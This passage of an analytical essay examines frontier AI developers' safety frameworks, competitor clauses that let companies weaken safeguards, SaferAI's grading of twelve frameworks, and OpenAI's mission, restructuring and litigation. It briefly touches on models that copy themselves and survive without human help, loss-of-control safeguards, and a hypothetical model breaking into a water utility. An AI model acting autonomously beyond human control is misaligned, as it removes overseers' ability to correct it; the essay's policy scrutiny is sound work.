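Anthropic first had to apply the threshold in spring 2025, under an amended version of its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). By then, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain such weapons. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using the new model, Claude Opus 4, scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including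 filters for questions about such weapons. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that it was.

Given the doubt, both companies chose caution, in line with the restraint framing. But their safeguards were ready, and neither is known to have delayed a release because of the finding. The decisions therefore show that a threshold can change how a company releases a model, but not whether it would make a company wait.

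Anthropic had also loosened some of its terms by then. Eight days before the release, it revised its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In 2023 it had promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. Yet Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no security or deployment standard for ASL-4 in the version of the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic had rewritten the policy in between, so it had probably withdrawn the promise rather than broken it.

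### The first three frameworks

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the 2025 versions of the three policies still had a similar basic structure. The early versions differed more in how firmly they committed each company.

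All three companies based their thresholds on dangerous abilities, but the abilities differed slightly. Anthropic's ASL-3 covered catastrophic misuse and early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help, defined as success on half of a list of tasks. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

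OpenAI also planned to test after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice, not counting any tests scheduled by date.

Anthropic committed outright to pausing training or delaying release if its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt similar ones. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above medium risk with safeguards in place, or continue developing one that still rated above high. Google DeepMind mostly described what it aimed to do, and gave itself until early 2025 to put its framework into practice.

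OpenAI left decisions to its leadership, advised by an internal safety group, and gave the board the right to overrule them. The board had dismissed Altman a month before this announcement and then had to take him back, which made this right look weaker. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer would oversee the policy and report to the board and the Trust every quarter.

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it ruled out loosening the restrictions just because rivals' models were dangerous too, since it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

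OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the trial version in April 2025. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had not affected its decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion because the harms did not fit its definition of severe. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI no longer promised tests at fixed intervals, and Stelling and colleagues gave the new version 0% for how often it required tests.

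### Seoul spreads the form

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless "adequately mitigated". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

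This spread the idea well beyond the companies that had invented it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025. The signatories that had not published one included Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed.

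The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. A company that set them very high could keep its word without ever restraining itself. Still, the deadline led companies to publish safety frameworks, several of them in the last few days before the Paris summit. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month.

Stelling and colleagues say Meta explains unusually well how its models could cause a disaster. Meta describes scenarios such as a model breaking into a fully patched company network from start to finish without help, and lists the abilities the model would need. Meta also commits to stopping development if safeguards fail. This commitment matters more for Meta than for most companies because it publishes the weights of some models and cannot recall them. But Meta would have to stop only if its model "would uniquely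 enable" such a scenario, so a model that matched one already available might never trigger the rule.

xAI went backwards between its draft of February 2025 and its final version of August. In the draft it said what it "would" do, committed to outside testing of its safeguards, and promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version it "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing has gone. The draft's specific capability thresholds disappeared too. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. It also released the model without a published report of its safety tests, although its framework said it would share evaluation results.

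The table applies the same four questions to the framework versions in force at the end of 2025. It draws mostly on passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, and uses biological weapons as the example where a company sets a threshold for them.

| Developer | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | A model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain the weapon | Stronger safeguards, and a pause in training more capable models if these are not ready | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes the threshold without equivalent ones |
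| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model could give novices meaningful help to make a known weapon | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI's leadership, whom the board can overrule | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A model gives enough help in a set of reference scenarios | A written case that the model is safe, and safeguards chosen from a list of possibilities | An "appropriate governance function" | Google DeepMind may weigh how much risk it adds to that from competitors |
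| Meta (February 2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Development stops if safeguards fail | A group of senior leaders | The trigger itself excludes a model that adds nothing new |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risks are "material and unjustifiable" | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" the system | Not clear | xAI has discretion at each step |

Google DeepMind's framework also became vaguer. The February 2025 version set one threshold at roughly double the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI research and named three internal councils to oversee the framework. The September version omitted the figure and the councils' names.

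### The competitor clause

The last column of the table shows how far the industry had moved since Anthropic's 2023 footnote. By May 2025, Anthropic had itself adopted a competitor clause. It said that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

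OpenAI's April 2025 clause attracted more attention because OpenAI put it in one plain sentence when it announced its new framework. The company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework itself set stricter conditions. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the rival had released such a system. It could then weaken its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly admitted to doing so, and if its safeguards remained more protective than the rival's. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment in 2025.

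The case for these clauses is stronger than it may seem. Suppose 100 people want to make a biological weapon, and a rival's unprotected model would help them all. If OpenAI kept its own filters, they would not keep any of these people from getting help, while honest biologists would still face refusals and might switch to the less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

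The example assumes the two models are interchangeable. If the rival's model is good at finding suppliers and OpenAI's is good at correcting laboratory mistakes, 100 people with access to both are more dangerous than 100 with access to one. OpenAI would need to test the rival's model thoroughly to rule this out. The rival might also fix its model next month, in which case OpenAI would have weakened its filters because of a danger that had passed.

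The larger problem arises when several companies have the same clause. Suppose two careful developers each block 99% of dangerous requests and a third releases a comparable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI's conditions would in principle let both careful developers drop to 51%, because each would still be more protective than the third and could argue that it had added little to the overall risk. The least careful company then largely sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's conditions at least require the others to stay above that company's level, while Anthropic's clause set no such minimum.

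Stelling and colleagues point out that under any relative standard, one company's weaker safeguards become part of the baseline for the others. They suggest that companies may need a way to coordinate to prevent this. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, careful teams become careless in much the same way, because each responds sensibly to what the others might do.

OpenAI also has a less visible way to take rivals into account. It compares the help a model gives novices with what tools available in 2021 could offer, so a competitor's new model cannot raise that threshold. But when its safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI doesn't attach the conditions of the competitor clause to this step. It could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient from the start and never have to announce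 an adjustment.

Competitor clauses have outlasted these versions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) devotes an appendix to the subject.

### Grading the documents

Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score better than phrases such as "we may consider".

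The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models possible harms, and risk analysis covers how much risk it accepts and where it sets thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
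|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
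| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These would be terrible exam marks, but SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. It is more informative to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt existing practices from banks and airlines.

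No company scored above 10% for its process to discover kinds of risk not listed in advance. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit.

A commitment to halt development when safeguards are inadequate is the core of the restraint framing, yet SaferAI gives it only 3.25% of the overall score. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all got 50% on this criterion, which seems generous to xAI, given that it only says it "may" shut a system down. The overall score measures how thoroughly a company has documented its risk management, so the individual criteria are more useful to a reader interested mainly in restraint.

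SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. Perhaps those five could learn from the others. But companies with weaker models risk less by promising a lot, since they are unlikely to reach the thresholds soon.

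Grading a company's documents cannot show whether the company follows them. A careful company with a brief policy will score worse than one that writes a good policy and ignores it. SaferAI also could not tell whether a threshold was in the right place, because it gave a company credit for defining one even if the company's models would become dangerous long before reaching it.

Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which also considers current harms and what companies share with outsiders, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. Anthropic and OpenAI came top with a C+. Cumming (2025) announced the results in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and said that the companies' practices did not live up to their promises. This is closer to a judgement of the companies' conduct, though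 some of the evidence came from their own answers to a survey.

SaferAI published an earlier rating, also on 65 criteria, in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported it that month. A 2026 revision of the December study still grades Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 version, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its index in July 2026.

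### Severe, acceptable, adequate

SaferAI's criteria also cover how much risk a company is willing to accept, and no company reached 25% on this measure. For full marks, a company would need to give numbers for both the severity of the harm and the probability it would accept. SaferAI gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage.

Some companies define severe harm with numbers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet xAI's definition but might not meet OpenAI's. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

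None of these organisations has said what probability of harm it would tolerate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels". If a model created a one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that killed 5,000 people, the expected toll would be 500 deaths a year; at one in 10,000, it would be one death every two years. Readers cannot tell from the word "acceptable" which of these risks Anthropic would refuse.

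Words about safeguards have the same problem. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework lists kinds of evidence, such as resistance to users who try to get round the model's refusals, but sets no limit on how often such users may succeed. Meta wants to reduce risk to "moderate levels", and the Seoul signatories never defined "adequately mitigated".

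The same difficulty arises with the hypothetical model that broke into a simulated water utility in three out of ten attempts. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Someone would have to decide whether the utility was reasonably hardened and whether a 30% success rate was high enough to meet the threshold.

Developers can fairly reply that nobody knows how to calculate these probabilities. The US nuclear regulator can aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation because engineers have long records of pump and valve failures. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, so a figure of 0.01% might be little more than a guess. Publishing it would still be useful, because if a company later changed 0.01% to 0.1%, everyone would see that it had become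 ten times more tolerant of risk. A company that promises only "acceptable" risk can quietly reinterpret the word at any time.

Vague wording matters more now that the law refers to the frameworks. Senate Bill 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework, and developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must submit a framework to regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The possibility of a fine gives developers a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A judge asked whether OpenAI had "sufficiently minimized" a risk would have no numerical threshold to apply.

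## 2025 to 2026: competing definitions of human benefit

A safety framework covers what an AI model must not help people do, but not what the model is for. By the end of 2025, three large developers had described that purpose differently. OpenAI promises AGI that benefits all of humanity, Meta promises each person a superintelligence to use for their own ends, and Microsoft wants a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and under human control.

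| | OpenAI | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | All of humanity | Each user | People in general, through particular uses such as medicine |
| Who decides what counts as a benefit | Directors whom OpenAI's foundation appoints, with some supervision by two state attorneys general | The user, within limits that Meta sets | Microsoft |
| What it rules out | In the Charter, uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | A central system that automates all valuable work | Unbounded systems that act largely on their own |
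| What follows from it | A public benefit corporation under a charitable foundation | AI assistants and glasses | Medical AI, personal companions and tools for clean energy |

### Meta leaves it to the user

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in July 2025 in a short letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted people to direct superintelligence towards whatever they value in their own lives. He wrote that others in the industry wanted instead to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer does.

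Letting users decide avoids the hardest problem in OpenAI's mission, because nobody has to work out what would benefit everyone. One person can use the system to write songs and another to start a business. But one user's aims can harm someone else. A company is also a user, and it could cut costs by having its AI do its accountants' work. If enough companies did this, they would bring about the mass automation that Zuckerberg warns against, even though each had directed its own system. People could also use a superintelligence to defraud or attack others, so Meta has to set limits, and users then no longer make the whole decision themselves.

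Meta also has its own interests. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show them. It excluded some sensitive subjects, such as health and religion. Some users may well prefer more relevant advertisements, but most could not opt out.

In the letter, Zuckerberg also qualified his earlier case for publishing the weights of Meta's models. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves users more dependent on Meta than open weights would.

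### Microsoft sets limits

In November, Suleyman (2025) announced a new Microsoft team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and now ran Microsoft's AI division, would lead the team himself. It would build systems that solve particular problems and mostly keep to one domain, with real limits on their autonomy. He wanted AI to remain "subordinate" and "controllable", and thought narrower systems would be easier to contain and align than a general one.

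His three examples were an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis, and cheap clean energy. The companion would help people learn, get things done and think through ideas. AI would help to make clean energy cheap by finding better materials and managing power grids. The companion does not fit his definition very well, because a system that helps with anything in a person's life is not really specific to one domain.

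Suleyman's best evidence comes from medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the published case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while he puts the limit for human doctors at about 20%. The comparison somewhat favours MAI-DxO, because the doctors in Microsoft's study had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. More importantly for his argument, MAI-DxO is software that coordinates other companies' models, and it got its best result with OpenAI's general-purpose model o3. A hospital can restrict the product to diagnosis, but someone still has to build the underlying general model and make it safe.

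### Does Microsoft avoid the choice between speed and caution?

Suleyman rejects "binaries of boom and doom" and the idea of a race to AGI. He makes a good point that the speed of AI development involves more than one decision. A developer could release a diagnostic tool quickly while declining to build an autonomous general system at all. Andreessen's manifesto and the 2023 pause letter largely overlook this distinction.

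Within each domain, however, developers still have to choose between speed and restraint. Suleyman stresses that they should avoid harm first and accelerate afterwards, which is the restraint framing's order of priorities. But he does not say how much evidence of safety Microsoft would need before it accelerates, or what it would do if the evidence were mixed. He also writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. Read strictly, his order would therefore require Microsoft to wait, at least for the most capable systems.

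Domain limits also separate useful from dangerous abilities less neatly than he suggests. He hopes AI will help run water systems more efficiently, but an AI that does this must understand their controls, and similar knowledge made the hypothetical model that broke into a water utility dangerous. Limits on autonomy, such as requiring an engineer to approve every command, would help, but they would also make the product slower and more expensive to use.

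Suleyman concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. If customers preferred a rival's unrestricted system, Microsoft would have to either lose business or loosen its limits, which is the same choice the other developers face. He thinks the answer is coordination between companies and governments, but he proposes no terms for it. He also asks whether developers are working for AI or for humanity, "and who gets to judge?" He welcomes accountability and oversight but doesn't name anyone who would provide them.

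The timing makes it even harder to see Microsoft as outside the race. Nine days earlier, OpenAI (2025) had announced a new agreement with Microsoft that allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Suleyman wanted his team to be the best place in the world to build AI, "bar none", and ended by advertising its new computing cluster and inviting applications. He may well mean what he says about limits, but he was also starting a competitor to OpenAI.

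### Six versions of OpenAI's mission

OpenAI has the longest record of written statements about human benefit. Its nonprofit states its mission in a tax form each year. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, collected the wording from all nine forms. They contain six versions of the statement, so it changed five times.

| Tax years | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | First version: benefit "humanity as a whole", help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
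| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the promise to share its plans |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | It aims to build and deploy general-purpose AI itself, instead of helping the world to |
| 2022 and 2023 | It adds that the AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | It keeps only the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

"Safely" appeared in only two years' filings, according to Gioino's own list, although she writes that it was in every earlier filing. Older versions referred to "safe" AI technology. The 2024 version, which became public in November 2025, contains neither word. It also omits the statement that OpenAI is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every version since 2016. That omission has received less attention than the removal of "safely", though it reflects a bigger change in the organisation.

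Alnoor Ebrahim, the professor who noticed the change, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profits before the safety of its products. He also expects it will be hard to hold directors accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. OpenAI had answered this kind of complaint when it announced its restructuring, saying that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". Elsewhere, it still describes safety as part of its work.

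A stronger defence of OpenAI is that the 2024 wording on its tax form repeats the mission in its 2018 Charter. The company had already used that wording for years, and the Charter has a section on safety. A mission statement on a tax form also matters less than the documents that set directors' duties, most of which OpenAI rewrote in October 2025.

### The foundation's share of the money

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. Any such change had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and objections from many outsiders, the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Altman (2025) told employees that the new plan would let OpenAI make "rapid, safe progress" and give everyone access to AI. He thus treats access to the product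 as a large part of benefiting humanity.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft held about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares, without the caps on profit that OpenAI introduced in 2019.

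Under OpenAI's earlier structure, investors' returns were capped and the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps. If those caps had totalled $1 trillion and the business eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake, ignoring any later dilution. If the business paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from the stake. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gains from the stake if OpenAI does fairly well, but loses heavily if AGI is as valuable as the founders expected, which was the case the caps were for.

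The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would recover part of the loss, but outsiders cannot calculate how much because, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out, OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argued for the exchange. He stressed that the foundation now has a direct way to get large resources before AGI arrives. A charity can spend money from shares on medical research this decade, whereas profits above a very high cap might never come. The foundation's first priorities are curing diseases and helping society withstand the risks of AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI employees, valued the foundation's stake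 at close to $200 billion by September 2026. It welcomes the money but considers the restructuring as a whole "a major loss for the public".

### The foundation's power over safety

Gioino confuses control with ownership in writing that the nonprofit ceded 74% of its control. The foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the details. OpenAI signed it the day before the restructuring in return for the state's promise not to object. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue new shares with a vote on directors. OpenAI and the Attorney General can each take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

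California's attorney general can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement, whereas nobody could enforce the Charter's duty to humanity. The company must also publish the Charter, including its promise to stop and assist, as the principles it will follow. It must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law alone would not require.

The most important term says that on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against profit. If delaying a dangerous model by ten weeks would cost the company $1.9 billion, they have to ignore the loss to stockholders. A weakness of this rule is that a director who accepts OpenAI's 2019 argument for raising billions could still count the $1.9 billion as money the mission needs.

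The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has what the California Attorney General calls "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. It can order further safeguards or stop a release even when the model meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. He sits only on the foundation's board but may attend all meetings of the company's board as an observer.

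The other seven foundation directors in October 2025, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance. It also means that most of the foundation's directors are supervising themselves when the foundation supervises the company. Each year, they must take training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their separate duties. Under the conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year.

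Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board had tried to do so in 2023, but its failure somewhat supports his view. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the foundation's independence, but the company did not reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

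Better evidence came out in 2026, when Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened. Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a few more days to complete paperwork. Still, the testimony clearly contradicts the claim that the committee has never held anything back.

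Not For Private Gain also found several problems ten months after the restructuring. OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only the foundation. It had added two people to both boards, and both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The coalition found no public sign that the committee of part-time directors has its own staff. OpenAI also has not published what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. If the company treated a release date as a commercial question, for instance, the mission-only rule would not apply and the committee would have no right to approve the date.

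### Who declares AGI

OpenAI's mission concerns AGI, so its relationship with Microsoft once depended on whether AGI had arrived. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. Investors could profit from that technology, while the nonprofit would keep AGI. In practice this was one of OpenAI's firmest commitments to human benefit, since it reserved the most valuable product for the mission. It also gave OpenAI strong bargaining power, because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

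Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but only confirmation by an expert panel would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, so the two companies had already given up the principle that AGI would stay out of commercial hands. OpenAI did not say who would choose the panel or which definition of AGI it would apply.

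Another amendment, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, left the panel with much less to decide. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel.

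Willison (2026) infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and The Decoder reached the same conclusion. They are probably right, since the payments and the exclusive rights no longer depend on AGI. But two months earlier, the companies said that their definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged, and neither company has published the contract. Microsoft's access to research methods might still end if a panel verified AGI before 2030.

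The change removes a bad incentive, because OpenAI could have gained a great deal of money by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by disputing it. But since no known payment now depends on the definition, OpenAI also has less reason to say precisely what AGI is. The term remains central to its mission, and the foundation's directors have to interpret it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the organisation, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a source of private wealth and Microsoft of helping them. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. By then he also owned a competitor,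 xAI.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had come with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and left after failing to get control of it. Two law professors, from New York University and Harvard, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, partly because it had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That gain answers the charge that OpenAI stripped a charity of its assets, but it is a weaker answer to someone who gave money so that AI would be open and safe, because a charity can become very rich while neglecting its purpose.

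On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct at issue as early as 2021.

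The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) shows that the verdict form asked only about these deadlines. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether the 2019 company or its successor breached one, or what a duty to benefit humanity would require. Both sides then made claims that went beyond the verdict. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", though the jury had not considered Musk's motives. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. If he won the appeal, he would presumably get a trial of the claims rather than a ruling in his favour on them.

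The case shows a practical difficulty with enforcing a mission that changes slowly. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, dropped the word "safe" from its 2024 tax filing, and abolished its caps on profit in 2025. A donor who sues after the first of these steps may have little harm to show, but one who waits for the last may find that a judge counts the time limit for suing from the first. Most of the people the mission is supposed to benefit never gave OpenAI money, so they could not have sued as donors. The two attorneys general are therefore the most likely enforcers, and they have agreed to the new structure.

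### Counting the word "ethics"

The three companies speak for people who mostly had no part in defining what would benefit them. Two academic studies published in early 2026 examined the language AI companies use to do this.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examines how OpenAI has used the vocabulary of ethics, safety and alignment. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 research publications that its staff wrote or co-wrote, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe" and "safely" counted together, and tracked how often each concept appeared per year. They also used software to sort common phrases into themes, and read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

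Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the publications (17.2%). In 2024 the website had 687 mentions of safety, 386 of risk and 7 of ethics. The article with the most mentions of ethics was about a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. Only 7 of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text. Publications with outside co-authors tended to discuss ethics more. They included two of the three publications that mentioned it most.

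Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and that this pushed aside questions of justice and the people best placed to raise them. They also accuse the company of ethics-washing, or using ethical language to improve its reputation without accepting real constraints. The first conclusion fits the tax filings quite well except for the last one, in which OpenAI dropped safety too. The accusation of ethics-washing is odd because OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics", so the word can't do much for its reputation. Talk of safety could serve the same purpose, but to show that, the study would have had to compare the talk with what OpenAI did, and it looked only at texts.

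The counts are raw totals, so part of the growth in mentions of safety may reflect how much more OpenAI was publishing. The website did not mention ethics from 2015 to 2018, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI gradually gave up an ethical vocabulary there. The phrase "benefit humanity" appeared 4 times in 2019 and 18 times in 2024, about 3% as often as words for safety in both years. It was always rare, and words for safety do not seem to have displaced it.

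Keywords can also mislead. Use of "policy" peaked in 2017 because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by examining the surrounding words. But an article about racial bias or protecting children deals with an ethical question whether or not its author calls it one. Because they studied only OpenAI, they could not tell whether it differs from Meta or Microsoft.

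### Essays addressed to humanity

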